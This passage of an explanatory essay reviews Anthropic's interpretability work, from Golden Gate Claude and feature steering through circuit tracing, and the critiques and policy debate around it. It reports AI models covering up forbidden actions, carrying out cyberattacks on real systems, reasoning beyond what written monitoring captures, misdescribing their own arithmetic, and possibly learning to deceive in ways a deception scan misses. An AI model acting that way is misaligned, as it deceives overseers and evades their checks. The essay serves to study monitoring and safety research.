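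He also scored the paper. It gained 1 − *p* for each thing it did and lost *p* for each thing it didn't, where *p* was the probability he had assigned, and the total was −0.74. The score equals the number of things done minus the sum of his probabilities, so he had expected about 3.7 of the ten and got 3, including everything he had thought more likely than not. His complaint that the work underperformed his expectations is therefore based on a shortfall of less than one item.

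Casper called the experiments brilliant, but his more serious argument, which did not depend on the score, was that they were illustrative examples chosen because they worked. In the steering experiments, for instance, the researchers searched through millions of features and reported edits made possible by the ones they found. Casper wanted them to list edits in advance, try to make them with an autoencoder, and compare the results with those of ordinary methods such as retraining. Without this, he argued, nobody could say whether the technique was useful for safety. He was starting to wonder whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability programme better than practical safety work did. He also objected that the company publishes its interpretability papers without peer review and promotes each one heavily.

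Templeton and colleagues compared steering with features to a simpler method. They subtracted the model's average activations on texts without a concept from those on texts with it, and steered with the difference. This worked about as well as the feature in two of seven cases and was not useful in the other five. But they had picked the seven cases because the feature worked, tuned the strengths by hand, and used only a handful of examples for the simpler method. They said that they had not made a rigorous comparison, and that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

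One commenter replied to Casper that the criticism was a bit strong. The commenter argued that it was important to learn how well the method works on larger models, since people could have guessed either way. The commenter was content for Anthropic to leave other tests of robustness for later, and noted that independent researchers could run some of those tests but not the experiment on a large model. The commenter also thought eye-catching results were important for building excitement about interpretability.

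This last argument has some force. A small field needs recruits and money, and an abstract result about dictionaries of features would not have attracted many people who had never heard of interpretability. The paper includes an advertisement for jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team, which then had 18 people. But excitement helps the field only if the method deserves it, which later experiments would have to test. If the excitement draws hundreds of researchers to the wrong method, the field could lose several years.

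Casper's harder predictions have at least held up. Manifold hosted a prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, on whether anyone would publicly achieve eight of the ten on a comparable model by late May 2025. It resolved to no.

### Steering under measurement

The first careful follow-up was Anthropic's own *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), which tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in the same model. The researchers varied each feature's strength between −20 and 20 and gave the steered model multiple-choice tests of its general knowledge, bias, and stances on abortion and immigration.

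Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. If the units are the same as in the May paper, the bridge setting of 10 was well outside it, which was acceptable for a joke but would be a problem in a product.

Within the range, many features had the effects their labels suggested. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature labeled as being about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A feature for awareness of gender bias increased measured gender bias by 10% and measured age bias by 13%, although it isn't necessarily active in texts about age. Two other features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, reduced bias across all nine categories of one test with little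 or no loss of accuracy.

The researchers explained that the surprises arose because they had labelled features by the texts that activate them, and a feature's effects need not match those texts. For the bridge feature, the two happen to match very well. Anyone who learned about steering from Golden Gate Claude saw one of the cleanest examples, and could easily suppose that turning up an "honesty" feature would be equally predictable.

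"Evaluating Feature Steering" reports that, in limited preliminary experiments, changing the wording of the prompt gave results about as strong and as specific as steering did. The study tested 29 features out of millions, and its estimates, based on ten answers per question, were noisy. Even so, it concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Golden Gate Claude five months earlier as a "precise, surgical change".

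*AxBench* (2025) made the kind of comparison Casper had asked for. It tests methods of getting a model to work a given concept into its answers, and simple methods beat sparse autoencoders. Prompting, which means asking for the concept in words, did best. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that bad labels caused much of the autoencoders' poor performance, and reports that autoencoders with a better labelling method performed on par with LoRA, a lightweight form of retraining that *AxBench* had used as a baseline. It still concludes that autoencoders are not the panacea people once thought. Matching LoRA is a real improvement, but prompting is still the best way to get a chatbot to talk about a given subject.

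Side effects may also become easier to anticipate. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports some success at predicting, before any steering, which features will cause them, including on Llama 3.1-8B, though the warning signs differed between models.

### Are they the right features?

Sparse autoencoders were always meant for more than steering. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the results of trying to use them to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones. They expected that a detector limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples, and so would work better on unfamiliar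 jailbreaks.

Instead, ordinary linear probes applied to the raw activations were nearly perfect and beat the detectors built from autoencoder features. The team deprioritized fundamental research on autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later explained that this experiment alone had not settled the matter. Several other attempts to find a use for autoencoders had also failed, and he thought that if they were as good as people hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, likewise found that simple methods could match autoencoders at tasks such as spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data. It did not rule out that autoencoders would help elsewhere.

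These results are stronger evidence against using autoencoders as detectors than against the bridge feature. An autoencoder can find a concept that nobody had thought of, whereas someone has to decide in advance what a probe will look for. Templeton and colleagues expected this to be the main value of autoencoders, and a test of detecting harmful requests doesn't measure it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raised a more basic doubt about whether autoencoders find a model's true features. Nobody knows Claude's true features, so they made artificial data from features they had chosen themselves and trained autoencoders on it. In the conference version of the paper, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while accounting for about 71% of the variance. Anthropic's autoencoders had accounted for at least 65%.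 Accounting for most of the variance is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder's features are right. The result doesn't show what share of Claude's features are wrong, because artificial data may be harder or easier for an autoencoder than a real model's activations.

Labels can mislead on real models too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a small experiment on three features that seemed to represent reasoning in a Google model, Gemma 3 12B. Turning them up never improved the model's scores, though it might have been expected to help with difficult questions. On a mathematics test, the model scored 20%, 10% and 26.7%, compared with 26.7% normally. On a science test, it scored 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, compared with 37.9% normally. These drops are at most a hint that the features don't encode reasoning, because steering isn't a reliable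 way to tell, according to the paper.

In January 2026, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt published the closest thing to an independent rerun of the May 2024 experiments, repeating the main ones on Llama 3.1 with publicly available autoencoders. They found interpretable features and steered the model with them, so the basic effect isn't specific to Claude, and Anthropic's report is no longer the only evidence for it. But steering was sensitive to the layer, strength and context, and they had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. Anthropic had encountered a version of this last problem when a single San Francisco feature in its smallest autoencoder split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Ronge and colleagues concluded that, for safety, predicting and controlling models' behavior is a better focus than interpreting their internal representations.

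### How much the bridge proved

Golden Gate Claude was a sound demonstration that one feature affected the model's behavior. Templeton and colleagues had found a pattern in the model associated with the bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge. Later work does not contradict this result, but it does contradict the impression that researchers can usually pick a concept, find the matching feature and adjust it without disturbing anything else.

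The demo did not show whether the bridge feature explains ordinary Claude's behaviour, because it did not involve switching the feature off in the ordinary model to see whether a mention of the bridge would disappear. The paper reports a few experiments of this kind on other features. In one, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball with "Sacramento", and the features whose removal made the most difference included ones for Bryant, California and capitals. The researchers called this a "somewhat cherry-picked example", and the method revealed no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts. Hardly any of the coverage mentioned the experiment, although it came closer to explaining Claude's behaviour than the bridge demo did.

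Anthropic nevertheless used the bridge demo to suggest that explanations were on the way. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for business customers, describes the demo and then lists what interpretability might do for them. Under "Regulatory Readiness" it says that the techniques "promise an audit trail for how a model came to produce a specific output", which would be especially useful to banks. The sheet does say that the research is at an early stage. But an audit trail explains a particular output, and the demo was not an early version of one. A compliance officer who had seen only the demo would have had no way to tell.

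It is harder to say whether the demo changed any policy or belief. Anthropic's policy team helped prepare a two-page memo on the research, which the company attached to its public summary, so it clearly wanted officials to notice. There seems to be no survey of what visitors believed before and after they talked to the model. In 2025, TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* described the demo accurately, making only the causal claim that boosting a feature had led the model to mention the bridge "no matter how irrelevant".

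## The circuit-tracing papers of March 2025

Golden Gate Claude showed that researchers could change a chatbot's behaviour by turning up one feature, but it did not show why the ordinary Claude gives any particular answer. On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two long papers on that question. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for making attribution graphs, which trace one output back through the model's features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time.

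These papers make claims of the explanatory grade, because they describe the steps by which the model reached a particular answer. Such claims are harder to demonstrate to the public than a model's obsession with a bridge, because anyone can see the answer but a lay reader has to trust the researchers about the steps.

### How researchers make an attribution graph

A layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. Most of the neurons are polysemantic, so a diagram of neurons influencing other neurons would be very hard to read. The researchers therefore began by training a more readable substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder copies a set of activations, whereas a transcoder reads the running total as it enters a layer and predicts what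 the neurons there will add to it. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the prediction for that layer and every later one:

predicted output of the neurons at layer *n* = sum of the contributions from all features that read at layer *n* or earlier

Transcoders are trained much like autoencoders. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

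Substituting the features for the neurons produces a replacement model, which behaves somewhat differently from the original. To study one prompt, the researchers correct for this by adding error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the neurons' actual output. They also fix the attention pattern to the one the original model used on that prompt. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes, which nobody can interpret, make up for whatever the features miss.

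The next step is to trace influences. With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a multiplication:

influence of *s* on *t* = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

A feature's total input is the sum of all the influences on it, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a feature for Texas receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a feature for Dallas, 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 from a feature for the word "state", and −0.2 from an error node. Its total input is 3.2, nearly all of it from the Dallas feature.

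Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They score each node by its direct and indirect influence on the output. They ignore minus signs, rescale the influences on each node so that they sum to 1, multiply along each path, and add up the results. If 60% of the input to "Austin" comes from "Texas", and 50% of the input to "Texas" comes from "Dallas", this path adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the score for "Dallas".

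Removing the low-scoring nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. Researchers can prune further, but the graph then explains less. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that it accounted for all the important influences. The default setting gave a graph with 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

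People then label the features that remain, mostly by looking at texts in which each one is active, and group those that play the same role. In one example, a small research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active at the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough, so two careful people could draw different diagrams from the same graph.

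The diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, then check whether the other features and the output change as the diagram predicts. They choose their labels and groups before they measure the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. However, the way they apply the change guarantees that features in the earlier layers will respond as predicted, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the effect on the model's output as the most important check.

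### From Dallas to Austin

The simplest case in the papers is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completed with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. A language model might instead have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

The graph contained a two-step route to Austin and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital" because it makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group then together promoted "say Austin". The shortcut led to Austin without going through Texas.

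The researchers suppressed each group of features in turn. Without the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features mostly intact. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

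In the most convincing test, the researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found features for California where the first graph had Texas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and turned on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with other places, though in some cases where the new place wasn't an American state, they had to activate its features more strongly.

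This is much better evidence for an explanation than the bridge demo. The researchers predicted an intermediate step that appears nowhere in the prompt or the answer, changed it, and got the answer that the new step implied. The 2024 paper included a similar example about Kobe Bryant and Sacramento but did not map how the features were connected. The result does not show that Haiku answered "Austin" only because it had worked out that Dallas is in Texas, since the shortcut also contributed. It also does not show how the model handles harder geography questions.

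### Rhymes, sums and opposites

The researchers found that Haiku had represented possible rhymes for a line of verse before writing it. They had expected it to improvise, choosing each word in turn and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both roughly rhyme with "grab it", were already active.

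These features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted another group of features that is active before comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the wording of the line changed to fit "habit" instead. They also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" at each token in turn, which changed the last word only when done at the line break.

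The researchers injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For instance, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which ends with the injected word but does not rhyme. One line listed among the successes ends with "a timid hare", so the rabbit feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

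Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, they couldn't tell whether the model had improvised or the transcoder had missed the plan. The injection experiment does not settle this, because it shows that the model can use a plan when researchers supply one, not how often it makes its own.

The arithmetic example is just as well known. Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated that the answer was about 92. The other used only the last digits, with a feature that worked like an entry in a memorized addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. This fits the explanation, but suppressing the features for the final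 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advised readers to treat the pattern with caution.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph showed no sign of this method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training texts, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning can therefore be fluent and wrong, even about something this simple.

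The addition-table feature was also active in texts that contain no sums. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the model could get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998. This is a valuable check because the feature played the same role in a setting unlikely to have been chosen in advance.

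In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and concluded that it used largely the same machinery for all three. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time, though this required six times the features' normal strength. Of the 27 features they counted as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. The model seems to share concepts between languages, but it would be too strong to say that it uses the same circuit for each.

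### What the graphs leave out

The authors estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said the published examples came from this quarter. They chose the prompts, which were mostly short, so the figure doesn't mean that researchers can explain a quarter of what Claude writes. Even a successful graph captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph explained a single token and took people hours to read, while an hour of ordinary conversation with a chatbot produces thousands of tokens.

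The substitute is also an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues ran their best transcoder for a small 18-layer model without any error correction, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, which made the test fairly demanding. The normalized error in predicting the neurons' output was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

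Attention is a more serious gap. A graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In the National Digital Analytics Group example, the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence on the answer. The researchers suspect it directed attention to the other words, an effect their method could not detect. They had the same problem with opposites, where a crucial interaction between the features for "opposite" and "large" went through attention. They called this a kind of counterexample to their approach.

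The substitute may also reach the right answer by different steps from the original model's. The researchers made matching changes to the activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that two changes point in the same direction. The differences then compounded from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. Transcoders with more features made better predictions but did worse on this comparison of their workings with the model's, although press reports on the 2024 research had left the impression that the method mainly needed more computing power.

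The diagrams are also neat partly because of the method. For a puzzle about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, an older kind of transcoder produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The new kind collapsed them into a single layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. If the original model contains that loop, the simpler graph is misleading.

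The graphs still predict fairly well how the original model responds to interventions. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between how strongly one feature influenced another in the graph and what happened in the original model when they removed the first feature. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, and a reader can check whether a particular arrow is real by looking for the intervention that tested it.

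### Thoughts, biology and living brains

Anthropic presented the research to the public under the title *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. The company admitted in the text that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do", although the title suggests that the tracing is done. The papers were unusually accessible, with diagrams that readers could explore in a browser. Willison, who had enjoyed Golden Gate Claude the year before, was delighted that neither paper was a PDF.

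MIT Technology Review, Fortune and other outlets covered the findings in 2025. By January 2026, journalists had written about researchers who study AI as if it were a living brain, and MIT Technology Review had put mechanistic interpretability on its annual list of breakthrough technologies.

The biological comparison that journalists used was already in the paper. Lindsey and colleagues put it in their title, compared their method to a microscope, and likened a map of connected features to a neuroscientist's wiring diagram of the brain. The comparison conveys some things well. Biologists know a great deal about particular organs without understanding a whole animal, and nobody designed the animal. The comparison should lead readers to expect findings that are partial and hard to obtain.

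The microscope is a worse comparison, because a biologist looking through one sees the cell itself, while an attribution graph shows a substitute for the model, with the unexplained part collected in error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues also warned that the analogy between features and cells "shouldn't be taken too literally", because a cell is well defined and a feature is not. The warning is in a note that few visitors to the site will have seen. A magazine's list of breakthroughs is even less suited to such qualifications. It can fairly recognise a promising method, but readers cannot tell from it whether researchers can now explain one answer in a laboratory or chatbots in general.

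### Does planning a rhyme refute "next-token prediction"?

People soon cited the rabbit couplet against sceptics, who often describe language models as mere next-token predictors that produce one likely word after another and do nothing deeper. They argued that if Haiku picks "rabbit" before it starts the line, it isn't just predicting the next token.

The experiments provide strong evidence that Haiku computes something about a word before it is time to produce it, because changing the features for a word at the line break changed both the end of the line and the words leading up to it. The reply is therefore right if the sceptics mean that a model computes nothing about a word until it is time to produce it.

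Haiku can plan a couplet and still be a next-token predictor. Developers train language models to predict the next token, and Haiku produced "rabbit" and every word before it one token at a time. Planning helps with this task because the people who wrote the poems in the training data often knew how a line would end before they began it. A network that represents the likely ending can therefore better predict the words that lead there. For example, "like" is a more probable fourth word if the seventh is going to be "rabbit". The phrase "next-token predictor" describes what developers train the network to do, but not how it does it. Calling Haiku a "mere" next-token predictor wrongly assumes that the method must be as simple as the task.

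The result is also narrower than the word "planning" suggests. In the published example, the model looked seven words ahead, in a form of verse where the rhyme leaves few possible endings. Lindsey and colleagues found planning in only about half of their poems, all written by one model, and they noted that other researchers had already reported signs of planning in models that play games. The result undermines the argument that AI poses no danger because chatbots are glorified autocomplete, but it lends very little support to fears that chatbots are secretly pursuing long-term goals, because choosing a rhyme in advance requires no goal beyond the end of the line. Anthropic's researchers returned to rhyming in July 2026, in an experiment for their paper on a "global workspace".

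### The open tools and what outsiders did with them

Anyone could explore the published graphs, but Claude's parameters are private, so outsiders could not make new graphs of Haiku or try the three-quarters of prompts on which its inventors had found the method unsatisfactory. In May 2025, a free software library called *circuit-tracer* made the method available for open models. It computes an attribution graph for any model that already has suitable transcoders, displays the graph in the same interface as the original papers, and lets the user set a feature to any value and see how the output changes.

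The library is a better public demonstration than Golden Gate Claude in one respect. Visitors to the bridge demo could only see an effect that Anthropic had selected, while users of the library can pick a prompt, form a hypothesis from the graph, and test it with an intervention that may fail. But few people have the patience or training to do this. Lindsey and colleagues conceded that their interface takes some time to master, and its audience was mostly students and researchers.

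Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode, EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire jointly published replications and extensions of the circuit-tracing work on Neuronpedia, along with a two-part video series called "Attribution Graphs for Dummies". The replications confirmed that the method runs on models other than Anthropic's, but they were not a fully independent test because Anthropic researchers took part.

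Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to a case where researchers already knew how the model worked. Knowing the mechanism beforehand lets researchers check the graph for missing steps, whereas an intervention can confirm that a feature matters without revealing what the graph has left out. However, mechanisms simple enough to be known are unlikely to resemble the ones that worry regulators.

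Meanwhile, the wider field was losing confidence in its maps of features. Astral Codex Ten describes how methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, and how different teams mapping the same model reported different results. This matters for attribution graphs because their nodes are features from a learned map. If another map divided the model's concepts differently, the arrows between them would also change.

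A later project questioned the method's first step, which is to replace the model's neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used open models to test whether single neurons could be useful for safety work. Shone was on Anthropic's fellowship programme. A companion piece argues that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. The researchers selected neurons by what activates each one and what it contributes to the output. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using methods that need training. The same approach detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. It also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models.

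Ameisen and colleagues had reached a less favourable view of neurons in 2025, when transcoders beat neurons on every measure of interpretability and accuracy their paper used. The two findings are compatible, because one concerns how well features explain a computation and the other concerns how useful neurons are for particular tasks. But if neurons are good enough for many of those tasks, researchers can avoid the expense of a transcoder and the doubt about whether it works like the original model.

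### Anthropic changes its priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was the first of the two to turn away from explaining models in full. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that his team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' scores for reconstructing a model, and that he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year. The team then shifted from asking whether it was on course to find a complete decomposition to asking what it could do with the technique. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urged other researchers to do the same, partly because more capable models had made it possible to test new questions.

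Anthropic had more invested in the older aim. Its chief executive, Amodei, had called finding out how models operate "a task of overriding importance", and the March 2025 papers were the team's most ambitious attempt at it. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who led the *Biology* paper, announced a change of focus in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). He wrote that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but that over the past year it had turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

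One reason he gave is that it may be getting harder to supervise models by reading what they write. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers can check this text for signs of trouble. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in a model's activations, developers will need ways to monitor the activations directly.

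Misconduct by the models was another reason. Lindsey mentioned cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, or what in its situation prompted them, and interpretability researchers are well placed to help. The whole company was moving in this direction at the time. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

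Lindsey's stated reasons for the change concern urgency. He did not write that decomposing models had failed, and the team is continuing some basic research, including work that describes models at other levels of abstraction. The change is still awkward for anyone who saw the 2025 papers as an early part of a complete explanation, because the team best placed to produce one no longer makes it the main goal. A monitor that reliably catches a dangerous plan would be valuable even if nobody could explain the rest of the model.

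Lindsey also listed "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" among the growing needs. His team has contributed to Anthropic's published investigations of recent cybersecurity incidents, including one during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. In these reports, Anthropic uses interpretability to explain to outsiders why its own product misbehaved, usually with a private model that they cannot examine.

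## Interpretability in government policy, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, a few weeks after the circuit-tracing papers came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay asking companies, researchers and governments to speed up interpretability research. He wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own AI systems work, and that this alarm is justified. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz had told two governments that researchers had already solved this problem. Amodei argued that researchers could solve it but might not do so in time.

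### A medical scan for AI models

Amodei compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scanner. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether it is working. Similarly, a developer would scan a new model for tendencies to lie or seek power, flaws that jailbreaks could exploit, and general strengths and weaknesses, then retrain the model and scan it again. He thought these scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models.

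Amodei warned developers against training a model directly on the results of the scan. If a scan finds signs of deception and the developer retrains the model until they disappear, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to deceive them in a way the scan misses. Using the scan too often to guide other changes would slowly cause the same problem. He therefore recommended treating the scan like an exam whose questions students don't see in advance.

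The essay uses the scanner comparison for two different aims. Early on, it describes a scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", which is the complete grade. Later, it describes a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. A detector could perform that checkup even if nobody could explain most of what the model does, much as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the patient thinks.

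Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly that within 5–10 years it would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If Anthropic missed its goal and his other estimates were right, those systems could arrive several years before interpretability could reliably diagnose their problems.

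His summary presented the findings slightly more favorably than the research did. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that total seems to include the millions of dead features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder. He described the Dallas example as a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin, leaving out the shortcut the researchers had also found.

But Amodei also gave reasons for doubt. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and noted that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand. His best practical evidence for interpretability was an exercise in which one team gave a model a fault, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools, but the exercise did not show that they needed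 the tools.

Amodei did not want governments to make these scans compulsory. He wrote that the method was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic had already suggested that California adopt a law on disclosing safety practices.

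Amodei also asked for controls on chip exports to China. He argued that if the United States and other democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to wait for interpretability to mature before building the most powerful systems. If China were level with them, they would not dare to wait. This argument depends on somebody choosing to wait, and Amodei admitted in a footnote that he was quite sceptical that even companies within democracies would slow down. He thought that truly compelling evidence of danger might just persuade them, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

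Amodei also had commercial reasons to promote interpretability. Anthropic planned to sell it, especially to industries that value explanations for decisions, and he said competitors who disliked this should invest in interpretability too.

### Objections from specialists

In May 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind criticised the case for interpretability, which he had once believed. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argued that no current line of research, including interpretability, would produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people.

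Nanda had believed that developers should look for deception in a model's internal processing, which would be much harder to fake than its answers. A sufficiently clever deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, so its answers prove little. He later objected that this argument compares the flaws of behavioural tests with what interpretability might achieve. Interpretability tools make errors even when a model isn't hiding anything. If a scan finds no sign of deception, there may be none, or the researchers may have missed the relevant feature, as Anthropic's researchers missed the features for many London boroughs.

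Nanda wanted developers to combine several imperfect methods. They could read a model's written reasoning, edit that reasoning so that the model believes nobody is testing it, question many copies of the model separately and look for inconsistencies, or set traps that tempt it to misbehave. Interpretability would be valuable in this mixture because it tends to fail for different reasons. Suppose that a behavioural test and an interpretability test each miss 20% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, the two together miss only 4%:

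0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

This is a large improvement, but well short of the 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe that Nanda suggested as a possible standard for high reliability. In practice, the two tests' failures would probably also overlap, since a model capable enough to pass one may be better at passing the other.

Nanda was not very confident in his forecast, partly because AI systems might one day do thousands of years' worth of interpretability research themselves. He had written his post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but he corrected it after rereading Amodei's essay and finding that it did not explicitly say this. Officials could easily misread the essay in the same way, since even one of the field's leading researchers took a stronger claim from it than it contained.

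On 15 May 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of work had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. They compared large models to the weather, a complex system that meteorologists forecast without following every molecule.

Their best argument is that an explanation simple enough to be usable must leave things out. The parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short an explanation captured everything the model does, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. Usable explanations will tend to omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

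This is a strong argument against ever reaching the complete grade. It is weaker against explaining one answer or against Amodei's checkup, because neither requires a short description of the whole model. But the point about rare cases also applies to the checkup, because a model might deceive people only in unusual circumstances that the researchers who built the scanner may never have studied.

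Hendrycks and Hiscott supported their case with a history of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to a network's decision. A 2020 paper reported that one such method gave almost the same maps after the researchers set layers of the network to random values, so the maps could hardly be showing what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear theme, but the theme vanished when they tried different texts. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Those neurons did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format.

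These are good reasons to distrust an explanation that nobody has tested on new material, but they don't show that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The researchers who studied BERT and Chinchilla reported these problems themselves, so the field was catching at least some of its own mistakes. The list also leaves out the circuit-tracing papers, then seven weeks old, which were a main reason for Amodei's optimism.

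The critics were sometimes careless too. In the newsletter version of their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that Google DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability. The company's researchers had announced this only for sparse autoencoders, and the version published on the AI Frontiers website limits the claim accordingly.

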